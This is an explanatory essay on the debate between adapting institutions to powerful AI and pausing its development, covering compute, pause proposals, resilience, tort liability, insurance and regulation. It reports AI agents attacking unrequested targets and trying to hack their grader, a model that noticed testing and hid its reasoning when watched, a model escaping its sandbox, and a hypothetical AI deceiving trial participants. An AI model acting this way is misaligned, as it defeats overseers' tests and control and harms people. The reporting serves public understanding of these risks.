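# Adapting institutions to powerful AI, or pausing its development

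## The choice between adapting to AI and stopping it

AI systems become more capable each year, and nobody can fully predict them. There are two broad views of what governments, companies and the public should do about this. One is that law, markets, regulators and public services can adjust to powerful AI and keep its harms tolerable, as they did with electricity and the internet. The other is that developers have to slow down or stop, because the adjustment will come too late or nobody could undo the damage.

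A laboratory might have the chips, data and staff to train its next model, but its engineers cannot tell what the model will be able to do. People disagree about whether society should prepare for such a model or someone should prevent its training.

### How developers train and run a model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. It is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The parameters start out random, so the output is at first noise. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a program gives the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token, or fragment of a word. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and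 repeats this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass a test.

Developers do not program an AI model's abilities line by line, so they cannot list them beforehand. They can forecast a planned model's average error in predicting text fairly well from smaller models, but they cannot tell from this forecast which practical skills will come with a lower error. They learn whether the new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, for example, by testing it.

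Training takes many chips because it requires so much arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, engineers count about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10²⁶ operations. One AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 8,000 years, while 30,000 such chips, linked so that they can constantly exchange results, would need a little over three months. Proposals to restrain AI development therefore often begin with compute, meaning the chips and the computing power they supply. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

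Running a finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, a small group of chips can serve a request, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. A rule against new training would therefore leave existing models running. Rodriguez (2026), in an explainer for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as before. Laboratories could also go on using their own models to write code and carry out experiments for the next ones. Using AI to build more capable AI is called recursive self-improvement, which in its full form involves no humans.

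### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because training favours whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be what they intended. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the laboratory Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that was scoring them. He concedes that the attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, though that interval is his own guess.

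Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The Hugging Face attack fell short of this because OpenAI stopped the agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of losing control, because any weakness in how people secure and monitor a system matters more once that system builds its successor.

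Tests meant to show in advance how serious the danger is have become less reliable as models have become more capable. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of good behaviour outside it. She also reports that the outside testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it.

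### From adapting to halting

People who favor adaptation alone would let AI laboratories train their models. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They would focus on resilience, a society's capacity to resist, recover from and adapt to harm, and they expect drastic intervention to make things worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

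Others would let laboratories train models on condition that they assess the risks, admit auditors and report incidents. A stricter version adds checkpoints. Once a model shows a specified dangerous capability, the company must prove that it can keep the model under control before it builds anything stronger. Rodriguez likes this logic because the delay lasts only as long as the problem does, but she doubts that present tests can supply the proof. In an essay that Common Dreams (2026) reported on, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

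Pacing means using rules to slow development without stopping it. The laboratory might have to wait some weeks before using the new model to improve the next one, or governments might cap training compute and raise the cap only gradually. Unlike a checkpoint, pacing does not depend on anyone recognising danger.

A pause delays the start of training for a stated period. If a rule or agreement binds many developers to the pause, it is a moratorium. A halt has no end date and lifts only when stated conditions are met. Politicians use these words loosely. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work) and "pause" other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The second measure is closer to a halt because it has a condition but no end date.

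### What the answers turn on

How strongly someone favors adapting to AI or stopping it depends mostly on their answers to four questions: how fast the effects of AI arrive, whether people can undo the harm, whether anyone can enforce a stop, and how much people would lose by delaying.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic and social transformation to take decades, because firms, laws and habits change slowly however good the technology is. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to say hello. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about diffusion, the spread of a technology into products, organisations and daily use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not spread in this way. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*,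 describes an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Slow adoption does not protect people from harms like this one, which did not come through adoption.

Adaptation usually means correcting problems after they occur. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers for the markets, as Narayanan and Kapoor recall in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. This approach requires a society that can still make corrections. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the attempt to build superintelligence puts that ability at risk and likens it to Russian roulette, in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. For most harms that people already attribute to AI, such as fraud or bad medical predictions, the market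 example seems the better guide. It doesn't help with loss of control, since by definition people would no longer be able to correct the problem.

A pause looks enforceable to the extent that training needs tens of thousands of chips in large data centres. It looks less enforceable as better methods reduce the computing power needed. Rodriguez cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones and reportedly used a fraction of their computing power.

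Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even roughly right, each year of delay in developing AI would mean deaths that could have been prevented. But stopping training would lose only the benefits that require stronger models, since researchers could still use the existing ones, which they have hardly begun to do.

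### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter that brought the idea of a pause to a wide public. Its signatories, among them Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now believes that an extra year or two would be well spent.

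*AI as Normal Technology* followed in April 2025 and made the fullest case for adaptation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the first appeal, which sought a six-month pause and concerned the next model, this one set no fixed end date and concerned a kind of system that did not yet exist.

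In July 2026, employees of AI companies published their own open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei borrowed the phrase for his September essay. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its training.

At the start of December 2026, the White House prefers cooperation to regulation. Six technology companies signed its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them that day. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by board committees by 31 January, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes "fiercely divided Cabinet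 factions" in the administration that a new task force has to reconcile.

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, but its membership is about to change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The Democrats can pass a bill through the House but have too few seats to enact one alone. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the president's veto to favour light rules. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

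Anthropic wants AI development to be paced by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei asks for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule that ties progress in capability to progress in safety. He suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a strong new model may help to build its successors. Anthropic's own first version of this wait is 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with much of the essay but distrusts its source. In remarks carried by Common Dreams, he told readers to judge the company by its lobbying, which he says has so far supported only one federal bill, a weak one drafted by industry.

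OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. The thresholds would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations, because perplexity measures average prediction error, which reveals little about particular dangerous skills.

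### Whether to stop, and whether anyone could

Whether AI development should be stopped and whether it could be are separate questions, and many authors answer them differently. Rodriguez describes a situation in which the public, many politicians and the heads of the AI companies all want a slowdown, but it does not happen because any company that waits loses customers, investors and researchers to those that do not. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Someone who shares that judgement about feasibility may still want a treaty to slow AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, would object to drastic intervention even if it could be perfectly enforced.

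Amodei calls a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but that objection applies only if a stop fails to bind them. He also cites the technology's benefits and believes people can build it safely, which would count against even a stop that bound everyone. Better ways of verifying an agreement with China would therefore answer only part of his case. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building powerful AI safely was impossible.

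If only the careful developers obey a halt, the others take the lead, so someone who would welcome a worldwide halt can consistently vote against a national one. But this reasoning holds only if it matters who builds superintelligence first. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to escape its builder's control has much less reason to want their own country to be first.

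## How societies absorb a technology

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic intervention because they expect societies to absorb AI by adjusting their laws and institutions to it while it continues to develop. Societies absorbed cars this way, without having to stop engineers from designing new ones. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that collisions with pedestrians in Britain rose and later fell, and they credit speed limits and road safety campaigns with part of the fall in deaths.

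The case for absorbing AI rests on three claims. AI changes the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise their work before a new capability has much effect. Criminals and terrorists can move faster, but people can strengthen the defences against them. And severe restrictions on AI companies would cost more than those defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor first made this case in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025. A year later the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the essay and thought the economic data largely fitted it. He was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because even developers do not know which dangerous abilities a model will develop. He thought this could justify keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied on 21 May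 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, and the Knight Institute also published the reply.

### From a new capability to an economic effect

A better model has little economic effect until someone builds a product around it, people learn to use the product, and organisations change how they work. Narayanan's slide deck *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares the essay's title, separates these stages, each with its own measure and causes of delay.

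| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people at a task | Capable models are still unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
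| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A law firm can learn little from this score, because lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Much of their work is tasks like drafting legal filings, which have no single correct answer and are therefore hard for developers to test.

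Reliability also takes longer to achieve where mistakes cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero could learn chess within hours by playing against itself because a lost game does no damage. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which engineers used data from driving to improve the software, but this took more than twenty years because safety limited how much driving each round could add. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

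People can adopt a product quickly and still use it very little. In August 2024, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of hours assisted, which implies that AI makes an assisted hour about 25% more productive. At that rate, AI would have to assist roughly 40% of all working hours to raise national productivity by 10%.

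Factories saw little productivity gain from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required different hiring, training and management. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to go through a similar period of experimentation with AI, industry by industry.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the reply from people who expect faster change. They say that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies, and that highly capable systems might remove the obstacles to their own use by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. Such systems might even redesign the workplace around them, which a dynamo could not do for a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations never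 write down much of what their staff know, and that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, which societies will not let anyone speed up at will. The case for faster change seems stronger for software and office work, where an AI system could test ideas quickly, than for medicine, where good design cannot shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years.

### Adoption and employment in 2026

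The economy of 2026 looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Thompson wrote in May, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, that US economic growth was average and unemployment was still below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even among radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years.

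Firms are taking up AI at a moderate pace. The share of US firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, it would take more than four and a half years to reach half of all firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%.

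Spending has grown far faster. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for AI safety with more than 100 contributors, reports that revenue from frontier models more than quintupled in a year. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold growth (Clubic, 2026, *'It surprised us'*).

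A rise from 18% to 22% of firms cannot explain a fivefold rise in revenue, even allowing for the different periods and for customers abroad. Much of the growth must come from consumers and from firms that already used AI and now use it far more. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that the intensity of use matters more than the number of users. User counts overstated how fast AI was spreading in 2024, but counts of firms may now understate it. Revenue measures only what customers pay, however, and McKinsey's flat earnings figure suggests that many of them have gained little so far. Bengio and colleagues add that doubts about the reliability and security of agents are holding back adoption.

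Young workers may be feeling the effects of AI first. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If employers are hiring fewer beginners and keeping their experienced staff, overall unemployment would barely change for years, even while young workers bore much of the harm. The finding is consistent with gradual diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor always expected some occupations to suffer badly, and they call for stronger social safety nets.

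Weak productivity growth today does not rule out a sudden change later, because one would expect it both from a technology with modest effects and from an early stage of a very powerful one. Productivity figures in 1900 showed little trace of electricity, which went on to transform manufacturing. Today's figures count against claims that AI has already displaced workers on a large scale, but they provide little evidence about systems that do not yet exist.

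### Attackers need not wait

In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the economic argument from the argument about misuse. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or wait for a new law before using a capable model, so slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse. It may even make matters worse, because a hospital that wants to use AI against hackers has to find the money, choose a product and train its staff, while the hackers can start immediately. Defence is therefore harder if organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

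Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in training models to refuse harmful requests, because models often cannot distinguish them from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email to an employee can look the same whether the email is for ordinary marketing or for phishing, which means tricking someone into giving away a password or other sensitive information. They would rely mainly on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which can work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

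Bernardi and colleagues offer a systematic way to find such defences by tracing harm from AI through five events. Developers create a capability, users gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Many AI safety proposals are meant to change which capabilities developers create or who can use them. Adaptation reduces the resulting damage without changing either.

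People can adapt in three ways, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes a dangerous use of the technology harder or more expensive, defence keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. A company can counter phishing by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance), teaching them to recognise suspicious messages and letting only a few of them open sensitive files (defence), and planting false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot tell which are real (remedy).

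Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation mainly because training is becoming cheaper. OpenAI spent an estimated $4.6 million or more on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A government that restricts models above a fixed level of ability has to watch more developers each year. Bernardi and colleagues still want restrictions on models alongside adaptation, as a country might cut its carbon emissions and also prepare for a warmer climate. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

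Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt repeatedly by identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it works. They concede that this process can be slow. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its harms became widely understood.

### Screening orders for DNA

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate their scheme with election manipulation, cyberterrorism and the loss of control to AI decision-makers, but it also fits biological weapons. Someone who used an AI model to help design a dangerous pathogen would still need to have its DNA made. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes DNA synthesis as a natural place for a safeguard, because a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule at that step.

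Laboratories commonly order DNA from commercial providers. A provider can use software to compare each order with known hazardous sequences, and if the software finds a close match, staff can check who the customer is and refuse the order. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, because it denies the attacker a necessary material without changing the AI model. Some attackers may still get the material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists early detection, contact tracing and quarantine, which can keep the first infections from becoming an epidemic, and stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics, which can reduce deaths.

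Screening DNA orders catches only sequences that resemble known dangers. Someone could use AI design tools to produce a sequence with the same function as a listed one but a very different makeup from any on the list, much as a paraphrase can slip past software that looks for copied sentences. Benchtop machines also let buyers make DNA in their own laboratories without ordering the finished sequence from a provider. Governments could require manufacturers to build screening into the machines, but owners would then have a reason to tamper with them.

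Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker also needs equipment and practical skill that no model can provide, and that AI can also improve the screening. Both points seem right and make screening worth having, but they don't show that defenders will stay ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

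### Finding flaws in software

Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent comes from cybersecurity. Programmers have long used automatic tools to find vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine treats the input as an algebraic unknown and solves for values that would cause a fault. For years, these tools have searched at a scale that people can't match without them, and anyone could download them. Defenders still ended up with the advantage, in part because they have deeper access to their own systems than outsiders do.

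Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful. For a short time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster patches (corrections to a program's code) and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), and governments did not have to restrict access to computers.

The tools of 2026 put more strain on the later steps of this process. Someone has to confirm each flaw a tool finds, then write and test a patch, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. Bengio and colleagues report that new models increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. With that increase, a team that used to receive 10 reports a month would receive more than 110. If it can still fix only 10, the backlog grows by more than 100 a month, and anyone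 with a similar model may find the same flaws.

AI can also speed up the repair of security flaws, and Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly helped to foil an attack in 2025. Large technology companies are probably well placed to benefit from such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They want security experts to use AI to attack these organisations' systems so that the owners can learn about the weaknesses, and they want bug bounties to cover more than technology companies' products.

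They also think limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, although they expect open-weight models to catch up within months. Those months would be useful to a hospital that already had a security team and a budget for repairs, but a hospital without them would be in much the same position afterward.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson did not say what makes an intervention "extraordinary", so Narayanan and Kapoor propose three features. The intervention is precautionary, meaning it restricts people because of a harm nobody has yet demonstrated. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification Narayanan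 and Kapoor demand for it.

By this test, voluntary evaluations before a model's release are a mild measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor call export controls on chips modest. They object most to limits on who may obtain powerful AI, such as licences for building it or a ban on open-weight models. They think nothing in AI is as hard to get around as the need for enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to keep dangerous models scarce would therefore have to keep extending its powers over what companies and researchers may publish, and it would probably want similar powers over the next technology. They ask supporters of such measures to state where they would stop. They also point out that the United States once restricted encryption software, which later made online banking possible.

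Some current proposals don't fit the three marks well. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be precautionary, but he wants it in law, so it would go through the normal process. It is also unclear whether it would burden the wrong people. Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of misuse, in which a criminal uses the developer's model to do harm. No criminal was involved when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so rules on how OpenAI trains and tests its models would burden the company responsible. By their standard, such rules need less justification than a ban on selling a useful product.

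They also have a more general objection. No one can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model, and they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the lack of data also prevents anyone from showing that the risk is negligible. Their better argument is that governments should prefer policies that remain useful if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

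Many of the resilience measures they recommend meet this standard. Early warning systems, reports of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers would help whether or not AI stays manageable. They admit that other measures, including open model releases and a system of several competing regulators, might not meet it, because these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously for now and be ready to change course. A government can change course on regulators more easily than on models that people have already downloaded.

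### Untested defences and weak governments

The claim that resilience costs less than restriction helps only if someone builds resilience and it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that efforts so far are uneven and largely untested. Its examples of resilience measures come from risks that did not involve AI, and there is little research on how well they would work against AI-enabled attacks. Researchers are also still deciding what to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring resilience to advanced AI, begins with the task of defining the outcome of interest. It also describes a tension between preserving existing institutions and transforming them, so two assessors could disagree on whether the same society had adapted well.

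Funding for societal resilience to AI is small compared with investment in AI itself. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting societal systems, worth up to £4 million in total, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million resilience fund. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on resilience is only one of several causes it will support. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and the backers of OpenAI's Stargate project have pledged $500 billion for infrastructure over four years.

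Markets underinvest in resilience because much of the benefit goes to other people. A hospital that secures its network also protects the clinics connected to it, which pay nothing. Such connections also mean that one weak organisation can hold back others. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline employees couldn't get to work by road or rail. A government that strengthens power companies but neglects the water supply may gain less safety than it expected.

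Someone therefore has to coordinate the work. Narayanan and Kapoor write of the American government that "we are not great at normal policymaking", and blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. To build resilience, Congress has to legislate and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and officials have to pass on warnings quickly to thousands of organisations. The president can act alone to impose some restrictions on AI companies. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on auditing and transparency, which both sides of the debate support. The voluntary accord of September has since brought promises of external auditors.

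This admission weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of resilience with restrictions, because they assume that a competent government would build resilience but consider how a real one might abuse restrictions. A slow, divided government is likely to handle both badly, though it may find half a dozen AI laboratories easier to supervise than every hospital and school in the country. They want to repair the normal process first, since the country will need it for later technologies too. They warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may have to adopt the extraordinary measures anyway, which would be more onerous and less effective.

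## What law can absorb, and how fast

Much of the normal policymaking that Narayanan and Kapoor want to repair is writing and enforcing laws. Legislators can make AI developers pay for the damage their systems cause, require them to carry insurance, or place them under regulators and auditors. They might also require developers to build software agents that refuse to commit crimes. But laws take time to write and enforce, and AI may change a great deal in the meantime.

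David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, gives an example from AI in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Two or three years ago, he writes, safety researchers mostly wanted developers to include alignment research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because models can also learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. If a law had made the earlier advice compulsory, legislators would now have to repeal it.

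Watney would therefore fund institutions that can change course. These include a body to investigate AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aircraft, and a federal testing centre with about $84 million a year. He also wants laws drafted in advance, because Congress tends to do nothing for years and then act all at once. For example, the United States created NASA and the research agency DARPA within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik.

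### Making developers pay

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it. It offers a partial way around the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators don't have to know which precautions will work. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out for itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, rests much of his case on this argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

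American claimants usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of his longer paper, explains that this would be hard because the claimant has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, "don't build the system" does not count as one. Weil would apply strict liability, under which developers pay however careful they were. Courts already apply it to unusual activities that stay dangerous even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

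Neither rule works well for the largest harms, because a company can pay only what it owns and what its insurers cover. Suppose an uninsured company worth $100 billion considers releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because it can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so it would ignore nine-tenths of the risk. If the catastrophe were bad enough to close the courts, the company would pay nothing.

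Weil's solution is to charge developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, fails to recruit enough participants honestly, and starts deceiving and coercing people. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It adds the expected cost of that risk, $2 billion, as punitive damages, which comes to $20 million for each participant.

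This would require a large change in American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards above nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the ordinary damages. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also objects that small accidents related to a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that the damages would give developers only a noisy signal about what to fix.

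The sum also depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. If the jury had chosen 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before a failure has revealed anything about the system's risks. That is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate more reliable.

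Weil concedes that his scheme would deter little if developers expected a catastrophe without smaller accidents first. They might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. He wants legislatures to set the rules in advance because judges could take too long to develop them. Tort law also varies considerably from state to state, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, so a developer could face different rules for the same model.

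### Insurance for a risk nobody can price

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer that it was safe enough or find investors willing to put up the money. The developer would then face the cost of a possible accident while it could still prevent it.

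Insurers price car accidents using millions of past claims, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. The losses may also be too large for them to cover. According to a legal complaint described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. An insurance law can therefore amount to a ban if it requires full cover for that risk, because developers could not release their models.

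*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they create. The United States did something similar for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what operators could owe after an accident and left the public to bear the rest. Weil thinks this is a bad model for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Charging developers for the risk would answer part of his objection, since they would no longer get the public's protection for free. But to set the charge, the government would need to know the probability of a disaster, which is unknown.

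### Regulators, auditors and obedient agents

Regulators for medicine, aviation or banking already have staff and legal powers, so they can act on AI in their own fields without waiting for a new statute. But a frontier model in training may not belong to any of these fields. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

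The obvious danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark would have the government supervise the private regulators and withdraw licences from those that miss their targets. This could work for fraud or medical errors, which happen often enough to measure, but it would work badly for catastrophes, because every regulator would have a perfect record until the first catastrophe happened.

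An audit is less demanding than a licence. An outside examiner checks whether the company complies with a law or its own safety policy. Auditors can usually establish whether a company monitors its agents or keeps its incident records. Certifying that a model is safe would be much harder, since the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra could not tell OpenAI whether that model was safe.

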